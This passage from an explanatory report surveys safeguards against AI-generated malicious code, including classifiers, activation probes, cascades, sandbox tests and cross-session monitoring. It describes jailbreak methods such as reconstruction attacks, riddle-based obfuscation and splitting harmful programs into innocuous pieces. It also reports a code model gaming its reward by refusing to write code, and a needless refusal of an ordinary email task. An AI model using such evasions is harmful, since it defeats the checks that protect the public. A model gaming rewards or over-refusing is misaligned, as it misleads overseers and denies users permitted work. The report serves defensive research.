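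A guard should also treat a failed analysis as a warning. If the model refuses to describe a program, runs out of time or returns an incomplete form, the result doesn't show whether the program is safe. ESET recommends further checks whenever a model gives no output. But blocking every such program immediately would stop more benign programs. On its first run, CHASE ran out of time on 25 benign packages and eight malicious ones. Blocking them all would have raised the number of benign packages stopped from two to 27. When Toda and Mori ran these cases again, CHASE finished all of them within three attempts and classified them correctly. They suggest sending any that keep failing to a person, along with the partial results.

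ESET also advises against letting any single model decide that code is safe. A second model may make the same mistake, so a different kind of check is more useful. For instance, a guard can compare the model's description with a sandbox record. If the program contacts a server during the test but the description mentions no network access, the description is wrong, and the guard shouldn't rely on it to pass the program. If the model describes a deletion that the test never triggered, the tester knows which branch to try next.

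## Safety classifiers now applied to generated code

CHASE took a median of four and a half minutes to analyse a package. A chatbot sends its response piece by piece, so a guard that checks it has to be much faster. Trained classifiers can score a response while the model is still writing it. Whether a cover story can mislead them depends largely on whether they take as input the request, the code, both, or the model's activations.

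### Open tools

Llama Guard 3, the Meta classifier that caught 8.4% of the scam code described earlier, sorts prompts and responses into categories of harm. One category, code interpreter abuse, covers attempts to misuse a chatbot's tool for running code, for example by overloading the machine or breaking out of its container. This category mainly protects the computer that runs the code. Ransomware that a user plans to run elsewhere fits better under a broader category for non-violent crimes, which includes hacking.

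Meta's CodeShield uses static-analysis rules to check the code a model generates for insecure patterns, such as weak encryption or a database query that an outsider could manipulate. LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in 2025, combines CodeShield with a jailbreak detector and an auditor that reads an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked it. None of these three tools targets programs that do the harm their user intends.

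*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a newer open model that classifies the user's input. Its developers first wrote a "constitution" that describes, for each kind of harm, the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to allow, such as defensive analysis, journalism and support for victims. They then generated training examples on both sides of each boundary. This should help the classifier distinguish a question about ransomware from a request to write some. But a cover story can still mislead it, as it can any check on the input.

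### Training the model that writes the code

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trained the code-writing model itself to reason through safety rules before answering. In the first stage, the model learns from worked examples that analyse the user's intent, go through the relevant rules and reach an answer that passed automatic checks. If a user wants to load a YAML settings file, for instance, the reasoning should identify one common loading function as unsafe, and the code should use a safer one. In the second stage, the model answers many more prompts and receives rewards for answers that pass the checks.

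PurpCode uses Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru to check code for security flaws, and a language model to judge responses against rubrics that prohibit malicious code and instructions for attacks. The judge in evaluation was a different model from the one used in training, which reduces the risk that high scores only reflect training to satisfy a particular judge.

At first, the model could earn full marks for security by writing no code at all. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the rewards on secure-coding tasks to 1 for secure code, 0 for insecure code and 0.8 for a refusal. If the model's code has a probability p of passing the checks, its expected reward for writing is:

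expected reward = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Writing code therefore gets a higher reward than refusing only if p is above 0.8. To discourage needless refusals, the team added ordinary programming problems and basic security questions, on which refusing gets no reward.

The training prompts include about 93,000 plain requests and 33,500 that use jailbreak techniques. Training on disguised requests should make the model less sensitive to wording, but it still receives the request and reasons about the user's intent. In one example, a user asks for a function that sends an email and reports whether it was delivered, and adds that security measures should not be considered. The model refuses, although the request would be an everyday programming task without that addition.

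According to Liu and colleagues, the resulting PurpCode-32B was safer on cybersecurity tests than OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and refused fewer harmless requests than it did before the training. Both comparison models are now old. The method also has no guard to catch any harmful code the model still writes.

### Classifiers trained on generated malware

A classifier can also learn from examples of malicious and benign code that language models have written. Pehlivanoğlu and Çoban (2025), in *Detection of Malicious Codes Generated by Large Language Models*, collected such examples from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. They converted each program into a list of numbers, using either features they chose by hand or CodeBERT or CodeT5, which are language models for code. They then trained several standard algorithms to distinguish malicious code from benign code. A random forest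 (a large set of decision trees that vote) using CodeT5's numbers achieved the best F1 score, 94.92%, on code from ChatGPT. The classifiers performed poorly on code from Claude.

These classifiers work without the request, but its wording may still influence them. Suppose a team asks one model for malware and for ordinary programs, trains a classifier on some of the answers and tests it on the rest. If the model tends to write names such as "victim_files" when the prompt mentions malware, the classifier can score well by recognising those names, and would then be detecting how the team worded its prompts. A model asked ten times for a keylogger may also write ten very similar programs, which a random split would spread across the training and test sets.

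More demanding tests would help show what such a classifier has learned. A team could train it on code from three models and test it on a fourth, remove names and comments, or request the same malicious programs in innocent terms. If the score stayed high, the classifier would probably be responding to what the programs do. The poor results on Claude's code suggest that a classifier that scores well on one model's code may not do so on another's.

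As with the package scanners, the score would also be a less reliable guide to performance where malware is rare. If half the test programs were malicious and precision equalled recall, the classifier's precision would fall below 2% when only 10 in 10,000 programs were malicious.

Some commercial products scan generated code too. Palo Alto Networks sells a service that checks model outputs for malicious code in seven languages, including Python, JavaScript and PowerShell. Customers can block what it detects or let it through. The company presents the service mainly as protection for businesses whose developers use AI, for example against models whose training data someone has tampered with. The documentation gives no recall or false positive rate and doesn't explain how the scanner decides that code is malicious.

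### Why Anthropic added the request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which used separate classifiers for prompts and responses. The input classifier was a language model that read the prompt and output its classification as the next token. The output classifier received the response but not the prompt. It had an added component that scored the response as it was generated, so it could stop the response partway through.

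Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around this arrangement. A reconstruction attack splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. In their example, the user submits a codebase in which several small functions each return a few words of a dangerous question. The user tells the model to join the words and answer the question with a pair of brackets between every two letters. The input classifier receives what looks like ordinary code, and the output classifier receives garbled text.

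An obfuscation attack disguises the answer, as with the reagents called "food flavorings" in the earlier example. In another case, a riddle describes hydrochloric acid as "winter's breath", and the model replies with instructions for combining "sun's fire" with "sea's gift". Without the riddle, an output classifier has little basis for blocking the reply.

Such disguises can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues still considered the attacks a serious concern, because the gap between the two attacks' scores suggested that attackers could find others that reduced accuracy less.

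An exchange classifier replaced both classifiers. The old input classifier did this job well without special training. To compare systems, people tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. The two later systems in the table use the exchange classifier more selectively to save money.

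| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Share of real users' queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

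The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 attempts would have uncovered about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce two or fewer roughly one time in five. Together, the three systems that read whole exchanges had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is harder to attribute to luck. However, the model they protected, the questions and the rewards for attackers also changed between tests.

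None of the eight questions asked for a program. The case for checking the request along with the output is also weaker for code, because a computer can't run instructions disguised as a riddle. The reconstruction attack is more relevant, because a user could have a model assemble a request for malware from pieces of a codebase. But if the model then writes the malware in a normal programming language, a check on the code alone could still catch it.

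### A cheap check before an expensive one

Running a second language model on every response is expensive. Like SkillGate, a cascade saves money by running the expensive check only on what a cheaper one flags. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, which used a layer requiring little computation to rule out most cases without an object.

In Cunningham and colleagues' final design, the cheap check is an activation probe. They calculate that a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. The system then combined the scores from both:

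final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination worked better than either check alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

The probe has to score every token, but its training labels cover only whole exchanges, which causes a problem in training that also applies to code. A disk wiper and a harmless clean-up tool might begin with the same 20 lines. If both appeared equally often in the training data, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on those lines, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

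Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They then weight the error at each position t by:

w_t = exp(s_t / τ) / Σ exp(s_i / τ)

Here s_t is the averaged score at position t, the sum covers all positions i in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions with low scores count for very little, so the probe can rate the shared beginning as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. This suits long written answers, in which evidence of harm usually builds up, but it may suit code less well, because a single short command can erase a disk and averaging could lower that command's score.

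A cascade also can't catch anything that its first stage passes. If r₁ is the share of harmful programs that the first stage flags, and r₂ is the share of those that the second stage then blocks, overall recall is:

recall = r₁ × r₂

With r₁ at 95% and r₂ at 90%, recall is 85.5%. If a friendly request lowers r₁ to 50%, recall falls to 45%, even if r₂ stays at 90%.

### Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks

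Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) describes a two-stage cascade of cybersecurity classifiers. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a language-model classifier, and their combined results determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, then added versions of those exchanges that imitated jailbreaks and attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. On most interfaces, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over when the classifiers block a request.

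In ExploitBench, a model has to write working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, which is strong evidence that they can detect this kind of work. But the prompts openly request an attack, so the result doesn't show how well the classifiers detect the same work when a prompt hides its purpose. They also took an average of 27 turns to flag a run, and the model may already have written useful code by then.

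Other tests let attackers change their approach. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns to complete short hacking tasks, and could go back and try again after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. In a public competition, participants made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most tasks, and only two that worked on a single task. Those two relied on reframing the particular request, adding supporting software, or both.

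The security company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed. It reported that the classifiers reacted to the wider pattern of the operation once enough pieces had appeared, not just to risky keywords. This is the most direct evidence that the classifiers respond to what code is for, although they also processed the requests. But testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about attacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one.

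Anthropic soon had to replace the classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new version blocked over 99% of attempts to use a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones. Anthropic also made the classifiers block many more requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin.

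Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same two stages, except that the probe now sends anything related to cybersecurity to the language-model classifier. The June description referred to suspicious traffic. If this reflects a real change, more of the decision now depends on the classifier.

Fable 5.1 also lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still blocks searches in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source. This rule depends on the kind of file the user supplied, which is harder to fake than a claimed job because the classifier can detect it.

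The Fable 5.1 classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's main test. For a separate test on vulnerability searches, Anthropic took examples from real traffic that its probes had flagged and had a language model label them, so that test can't reveal the kinds of exchange the probes miss.

Anthropic's updated automated attack test includes a task that closely resembles the harmful version of this report's file-encryption program. The attacker must get the model to encrypt a victim's folder, lock the key so that only the attacker can recover it, and contact the attacker's server. An automatic check in a sandbox then determines whether this happened. Anthropic thus judges the attack by what the code does, while the classifiers assess the exchange that produced it. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5. Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, also has strong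 cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two overlapping systems. For the larger models, Sol and Terra, activation classifiers monitor for signs that the model is about to produce something harmful. If they find any, the user's screen stops updating while a separate check examines the content, and the response then either continues or ends. OpenAI trains the activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

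The other system covers all three GPT-5.6 models. A fast topic filter checks whether a message is about biology or cybersecurity. If it is, a "safety reasoner" compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The reasoner resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI that checks content against a written policy. OpenAI kept these safeguards in an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6.

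The topic filter could miss dual-use code. It might not classify a program that encrypts files and deletes the originals as cybersecurity if the user calls it a backup tool, and the program would then never reach the safety reasoner. On Sol and Terra, a topic classifier that reads activations could also flag the program, but the request's harmless-sounding wording affects those activations too.

OpenAI measured recall on difficult examples, which included borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigators and artificial examples.

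| What the monitor judged | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated responses | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

Each overall figure is higher than the two above it, so it can't be their average. The overall figures probably count a conversation as caught if the monitor flagged either the prompt or the response. In that case, checking prompts as well as responses added about five percentage points in biology but less than one in cybersecurity. If the two checks had made independent errors, their combined recall in cybersecurity would have been about 95%. Instead, the check on prompts missed almost all the cybersecurity conversations that the check on responses missed.

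This supports putting most of the effort into checking responses when the subject is cyberattacks. It doesn't show that checking the code alone is enough, because OpenAI doesn't state whether the safety reasoner also sees the user's request when it judges a response. The cybersecurity responses in the test set can also include explanations and instructions as well as programs. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the monitor may catch more than 80.6% of ordinary harmful requests.

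OpenAI also searched automatically for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark whose tasks involve reproducing known software flaws. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore hardly weakened the model, unlike the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested on science questions. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened its defences.

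The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests, often within hours. Its testers could see the safety reasoner's thinking, the exact policy and the classifiers' verdicts, which real attackers can't see. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

Completion rates can mislead readers about how much the classifiers contribute. According to The Next Web, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* explains that Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards, although the model can still refuse. So the model's own training accounts for nearly all the refusals on these requests. The classifiers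 matter more when a jailbreak or cover story has already got the model to comply.

### Which systems can judge the code alone

| System | What it sees | What it looks for | Can the request affect its verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeShield | Code | Insecure code | Only through the code |
| Classifiers trained on generated malware | Code | Malicious code | Only through the code |
| Palo Alto Networks' scanner | Code in model outputs | Malicious code | Probably only through the code |
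| HaloGuard 1.0 | User's input | Harmful requests | Yes |
| PurpCode | Request, while writing the answer | Insecure code and help with attacks | Yes |
| Anthropic's cyber classifiers | Activations and the exchange | Help with cyberattacks | Yes |
| OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 | Activations, prompts and responses | Help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical harm | Yes, through the activations; unclear for the safety reasoner |

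The systems that have faced the most determined attackers all use the request in some way. Systems that judge only the code either look for accidental flaws or have much weaker evidence that they work. But the request may not be why the stronger systems work, since Anthropic and OpenAI also have larger models, more training data and paid testers.

A direct comparison would change only the request. Researchers could take a few hundred programs whose behaviour they had confirmed in a sandbox, and pair each with an openly malicious request, a neutral one and an innocent one. They would report how often each classifier's verdict on the same program changed with the request. A code-only classifier's verdict would never change, but its recall and false positive rate would show how much accuracy it loses by ignoring the request. An exchange classifier should ideally become stricter after a malicious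 request without becoming more lenient after an innocent one. Neither company's system cards report such a test.

A guard can also enforce that pattern directly. Let A be the probability of harm that a classifier assigns to the code alone, and B the probability that an exchange classifier assigns to the same code with the request. The guard can then use:

risk = max(A, B)

Suppose the guard blocks anything above 0.5, the code alone scores 0.7, and a convincing cover story lowers the exchange score to 0.1. The guard uses the higher score, 0.7, and blocks the program, whereas averaging the two would give 0.4 and let it pass. An openly malicious request can still raise the risk score, but no cover story can bring it below the score for the code. The guard would also block an honest user's program if it scored 0.7, however good their explanation.

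## Harmful programs requested in parts

Even a guard that is unaffected by cover stories checks only one program at a time. A user can request a program in parts, over several messages or conversations, and the harm may appear only once the parts are combined.

A user could request the file-encryption program as three separate functions. One lists the files in a folder, another encrypts a file with a given key, and the third deletes a file. Photo albums list files, messaging apps encrypt them and clean-up tools delete them, so a guard that blocked any of these functions would block much ordinary programming. In the version that keeps no copy of the key, a fourth function sends a short text to a web address. None of the four functions, read alone, shows that this text is the only key to the encrypted files, or that the program has deleted the originals.

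A guard that judges each program alone cannot exactly enforce a policy that permits the programs p₁ and p₂ but forbids their combination. If the guard passes both, the user can combine them, and if it blocks either one, it denies everyone a permitted program. This limit would hold even if the guard could determine exactly what each program does, so undecidability isn't the cause.

A guard that remembers a user's earlier requests can enforce the policy by allowing whichever program the user requests first and blocking the other. Its second verdict can be only as accurate as its record of what the user already has. Even a complete record doesn't close the capability-intent gap, because the first three functions together could still become either a backup tool or ransomware.

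### Combining permitted outputs

Glukhov and colleagues made the general argument in 2023. They write a forbidden text w as:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A harmful program can be split into permitted pieces, e₁ to eₙ, and a structure S that joins them. Ransomware, for example, can be built from functions that are individually harmless. Any text can be split into permitted pieces, because the pieces can be as small as single letters, which any useful model must be able to produce. When a user requests the pieces in separate conversations, a filter that checks only one output has no access to the other pieces or to S.

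They conclude that filtering can't guarantee security without severely restricting the model, for instance to a list of approved inputs and outputs. Even then, the provider would have to check a vast number of combinations. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

The argument depends on the user knowing S and which pieces to request. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a strong assumption. Someone who can spell out a forbidden program letter by letter already has the program, so the model contributes nothing. Similarly, someone able to write the rest of a ransomware program could copy file-listing code from a programming tutorial.

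How much the pieces help depends on the task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measure this as "uplift" on a set of harmful tasks T:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

The first term is the share of tasks an attacker completes with help from a strong model with safeguards. The second is the share a weaker model without safeguards completes when asked directly. If the pieces are easy to get elsewhere, Δ is close to zero. But on difficult biology questions, Brown and colleagues found that splitting a task reduced refusals and gave attackers substantial uplift.

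The argument that the pieces are available anyway is more convincing for simple ransomware than for an attack on a newly discovered flaw. But the hardest piece of such an attack may look suspicious enough for an ordinary guard to catch. Joining the pieces is also less of an obstacle now that coding agents routinely combine functions into working programs, although if the guarded model does the joining, the guard can check the whole program.

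### Keeping a summary of the conversation

A guard can start by remembering the current conversation:

1. After each response, a model adds a neutral description of the new code to a list, such as "encrypts a file with a given key".
2. It records how the new code connects to earlier pieces, for example that two functions use the same key.
3. Before the guard delivers the next piece, another model compares the updated list with a written policy.

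When the user requests the fourth function, the list would show that the program encrypts files, deletes the originals and is about to send something elsewhere. The guard could then check whether a copy of the encryption key remains.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors with different amounts of memory. The benchmark contains about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work, including harmful tasks split into three to thirteen requests. The tasks cover much more than programming. The table gives results on the split tasks for one monitoring model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, at the best settings with a false positive rate of at most 10%. A flag counts as well timed if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal.

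| What the monitor uses | Recall | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Full history, to judge the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Full history, to judge the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotes extracted from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Memory clearly improved recall, but the monitors often raised the alarm too early, at preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. A coding guard that did the same might stop a user who had so far asked only for a program that lists files. Extracting quotes, the method closest to a running summary, gave the best timing but slightly lower recall.

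A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for most uses. At a limit of 2%, the three main monitors had no usable setting in five of six tests, which covered split tasks and malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. With most monitoring models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts even though the agent had refused the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because no harm followed, but a provider looking for attackers might want to know about the attempt.

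Rereading the history is expensive. If a conversation has N messages of equal length L, reading each one once takes N × L tokens, but rereading everything after each message takes:

L × N(N + 1)/2

Rereading the whole conversation at each new message takes about 37 times as much reading as going through it once, for a conversation of 72 messages of similar length. A fixed-length summary avoids most of this rereading, but it may omit a harmless-looking detail that matters later.

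### Judging the repository and the assembled program

When an agent works in a repository, the shared folder of a project's code, the separately requested pieces of a program end up in one place. A guard can apply each change to a copy of the repository and examine the result instead of the change alone. Taint analysis could then follow a key from a function in one file to a web request in another.

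*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested reviewers on 199 sequences of three routine-looking tasks that together introduce a security hole. The harm is a deliberately planted flaw rather than ransomware. The researchers attacked each assembled program in a container, so they knew which holes were real without relying on a reviewer's opinion.

Language models that reviewed the combined change approved 24.8% of the vulnerable programs on average, and 16.4% when they could also see the full code. With the extra code, Claude and OpenAI's Codex models approved 10 to 15 percentage points fewer, but Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, approved 11 points more, apparently because the extra code distracted it from the change.

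Telling the reviewers to think like attackers helped more. The five models tested this way missed between 3.0% and 17.6%. Gemma-4-E4B caught 88.4% for about $0.001 per review, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97.0% for about $0.18. The comparison may overstate the new instruction's benefit, because Steinberg and Gal selected their sequences partly for getting past reviewers with ordinary instructions. Gemma-4-E4B also flagged 4.6% of 608 real code changes. If 1 in 1,000 changes were harmful, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

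Having a language model read whole repositories costs more as they grow. *MalTotal* (2026), a study of malicious code in repositories, estimates that reading a million of them in full would cost over $26,000, compared with $625 for short extracts. Choosing the extracts is harder when the harm comes from pieces of code working together. A deletion function may look irrelevant without the code showing that it runs on files the program has just encrypted.

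The most direct check is to run the assembled program. Whenever a new piece arrives, the guard can join it to the code already in the repository or conversation and repeat the earlier sandbox test on the result. A chatbot provider can't test a program that the user assembles on their own computer. But programs rarely work the first time, so the user may paste the assembled code back in for debugging, which lets the guard check the whole program, including any parts the user wrote.

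### Linking conversations over time

A summary that disappears with the conversation is no help when a user starts a new one. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose keeping an inventory for each user. Experts first break each type of attack into the capabilities it requires. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which capabilities they contain. If vⱼ is the list of zeros and ones for session j, the user's inventory is:

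V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₖ

Once any session has produced a capability, it stays in the inventory, and producing it again changes nothing. The system flags the user when the inventory covers a chosen fraction of the requirements for an attack. For the file-encryption example, the requirements might be listing, encrypting and deleting files, and sending a key away. Because the model doesn't read the requests, a cover story can't directly affect the result.

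On 336 test scenarios, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. Giving a model the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions caught 72.0%, and the inventory caught 75.0%. Both of these methods had a precision of about 95%, but the harmless examples included ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and a developer of backup software could collect the same capabilities as an extortionist. The inventory also misses any attack that the experts haven't broken down in advance.

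Giving a detector the whole history may work no better than giving it selected parts. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 26 attacks spread over many sessions, then on versions that another model had reworded to make individual sessions look innocent.

| What the detector reads | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms on difficult harmless cases |
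|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| All user messages | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The detector missed half of the reworded attacks even though it had the full history, which fitted easily within the model's limits. There were too few cases to measure the differences precisely. Brown and colleagues also had some success with selecting the most suspicious prompts. Llama-3-70B ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 71% of the time, but ranked harmful users above harmless ones 86% of the time when it saw up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts. A large number of harmless requests in the history still weakened detection.

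Researchers disagree about what to track. Azarafrooz favours the user's messages, because the attacker's goal G shapes the messages M, which shape the agent's actions A. By a standard result in information theory, the actions can't then contain more information about the goal than the messages do:

I(G; M) ≥ I(G; A)

Isak and Dressman prefer to check outputs because a user can easily reword a request. The inequality is consistent with their preference, because it limits how much information the messages and actions contain but doesn't guarantee that a detector can extract that information. An attacker chooses the messages partly to prevent a detector from doing so.

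All these systems depend on the provider knowing which sessions belong to the same person. Isak and Dressman suggest investigating payment details, device fingerprints and internet addresses as ways to link accounts. But linking accounts too broadly creates false alarms. Suppose each harmless user has an independent 5% chance of requesting each of three functions in a month. One user has about a 0.01% chance of requesting all three, but 50 people who share an office internet address have about a 79% chance of collectively requesting all three.

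### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Linking requests over time also requires storing them. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Claude Fable 5, including for business customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that sophisticated misuse can involve tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and immediately discarding it isn't enough. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found retention difficult to accept. Some handle legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see.

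Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is the company's attempt to satisfy both sides. It entered public beta in November 2026, as Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports. The process has four main steps:

1. The customer stores records of its use of Claude in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys if it wishes.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or signs of stolen login details.
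3. They send any flags directly to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff investigate, with no need for anyone at Anthropic to read the conversations.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and transfers. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that customers must still keep data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, and that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

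The arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief using an employee's account. It would help much less if the customer were the attacker, because the attacker would receive the flags. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false positive rates, and no information on whether the system can link activity across customers.

Keeping an inventory can catch a much larger share of attackers, but the provider has to monitor many users for each additional attacker it catches. Suppose 100 of a provider's million users split harmful tasks across sessions. At the rates Isak and Dressman measured, checking sessions separately would catch about 45 of them, and keeping an inventory would catch 75. The provider would catch about 30 more attackers by keeping records on all million users.

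A provider could limit those records to a list of capabilities extracted after each session and delete the conversation itself, which would reveal far less about users if the data leaked. But an investigator would then have no conversation to check when the system flagged someone, and the provider couldn't search past sessions for a type of attack that its experts identified later.

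## False alarms and access for legitimate users

One drawback of checking generated code is keeping records on a million users to catch 30 more attackers. Another is that checks can wrongly block harmless users' programs. Because harmful programs are rare, even an accurate check can block far more harmless programs than harmful ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful. A check with 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate stops 95 of the 100. It also stops about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless outputs, or about 53 for every harmful one it stops, so its precision is about 1.9%.

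If π is the share of outputs that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Better recall would hardly help, since a check that caught all 100 harmful outputs would still have a precision of only about 2%. For precision to reach 50%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless output in 10,000. Precision also depends heavily on π, which providers can only estimate. If 1% of the outputs were harmful, the original check would have a precision of about 66%.

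A second check can examine only what the first one flags. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and removes 98% of the false ones, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless outputs remain. Precision rises to about 47%, while overall recall falls from 95% to about 90%.

This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently. Suppose instead that 500 of the 5,000 false alarms are backup tools and similar programs that both checks flag as harmful. The second check removes 98% of the other 4,500 but none of these 500, which leaves 590 false alarms and a precision of only about 13%.

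The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence. A classifier that relies on the same function names as the first will tend to make the same mistakes. Running the code in a sandbox might instead show that the owner can restore the files it encrypts.

### Cheap checks first

If a guard blocks only programs that both checks flag, the order of the checks doesn't affect which programs it blocks, but it does affect how much machine time the guard needs. At CHASE's median of four and a half minutes per package, a million outputs would take more than eight years of machine time, while the 5,095 that the first check flagged would take about 16 days.

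A fast first check also shortens waits for users, because more than 99% of them get their code without a test run or a long analysis by a reasoning model. This is why activation probes and pattern searches usually come first.

False alarms are less serious than misses at the first check, because later checks never receive the programs it clears. But a more sensitive first check also sends more harmless programs to the second. If it had a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 2%, the second check would receive four times as many outputs. At the end, 94 harmful and 400 harmless outputs would remain, for a precision of about 19%.

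### Screening Python packages

PyPI began a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of harmless packages it flagged.

The detector in *One Detector Fits All*, tuned to a false positive rate of 0.1%, did much better. Its precision was about 53%, with about 2.5 malicious packages and 2 false alarms a day among some 2,500 packages. Malware is also more common on PyPI than in the million-output example, since at least one in 1,000 packages was malicious. If only one in 10,000 had been, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 10%.

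The team also tuned the detector for a multinational software company, whose security staff could accept more false alarms in order to miss less malware. The target false positive rate was 10%, but the staff had only 1.24 false alarms a day to review because the detector checked just 1,596 packages in 37 days.

A popular chatbot has the same problem with false alarms as PyPI, but on a larger scale. If it writes a million harmless programs a day, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 1,000 of them. A registry reviewer can clear a false alarm in a few minutes, but a chatbot that blocks code automatically interrupts someone's work each time.

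### Anthropic's safety margin

Some false alarms are deliberate. In its June 2026 post on redeploying Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that its classifiers block anyway. The classifiers allow only requests that look very clearly safe.

The margin protects against both classifier errors and jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives a request for an attack program a harm score of 0.9, and a cover story lowers the score to 0.4. A guard that blocks above 0.5 would pass the request, but one that blocks above 0.2 would still stop it. The stricter guard would also stop every honest request that scored between 0.2 and 0.5. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks unlock only material within the margin, which was already unlikely to do harm.

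Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the false alarms to frustrate users, but considered them acceptable in exchange for releasing the model's other abilities widely.

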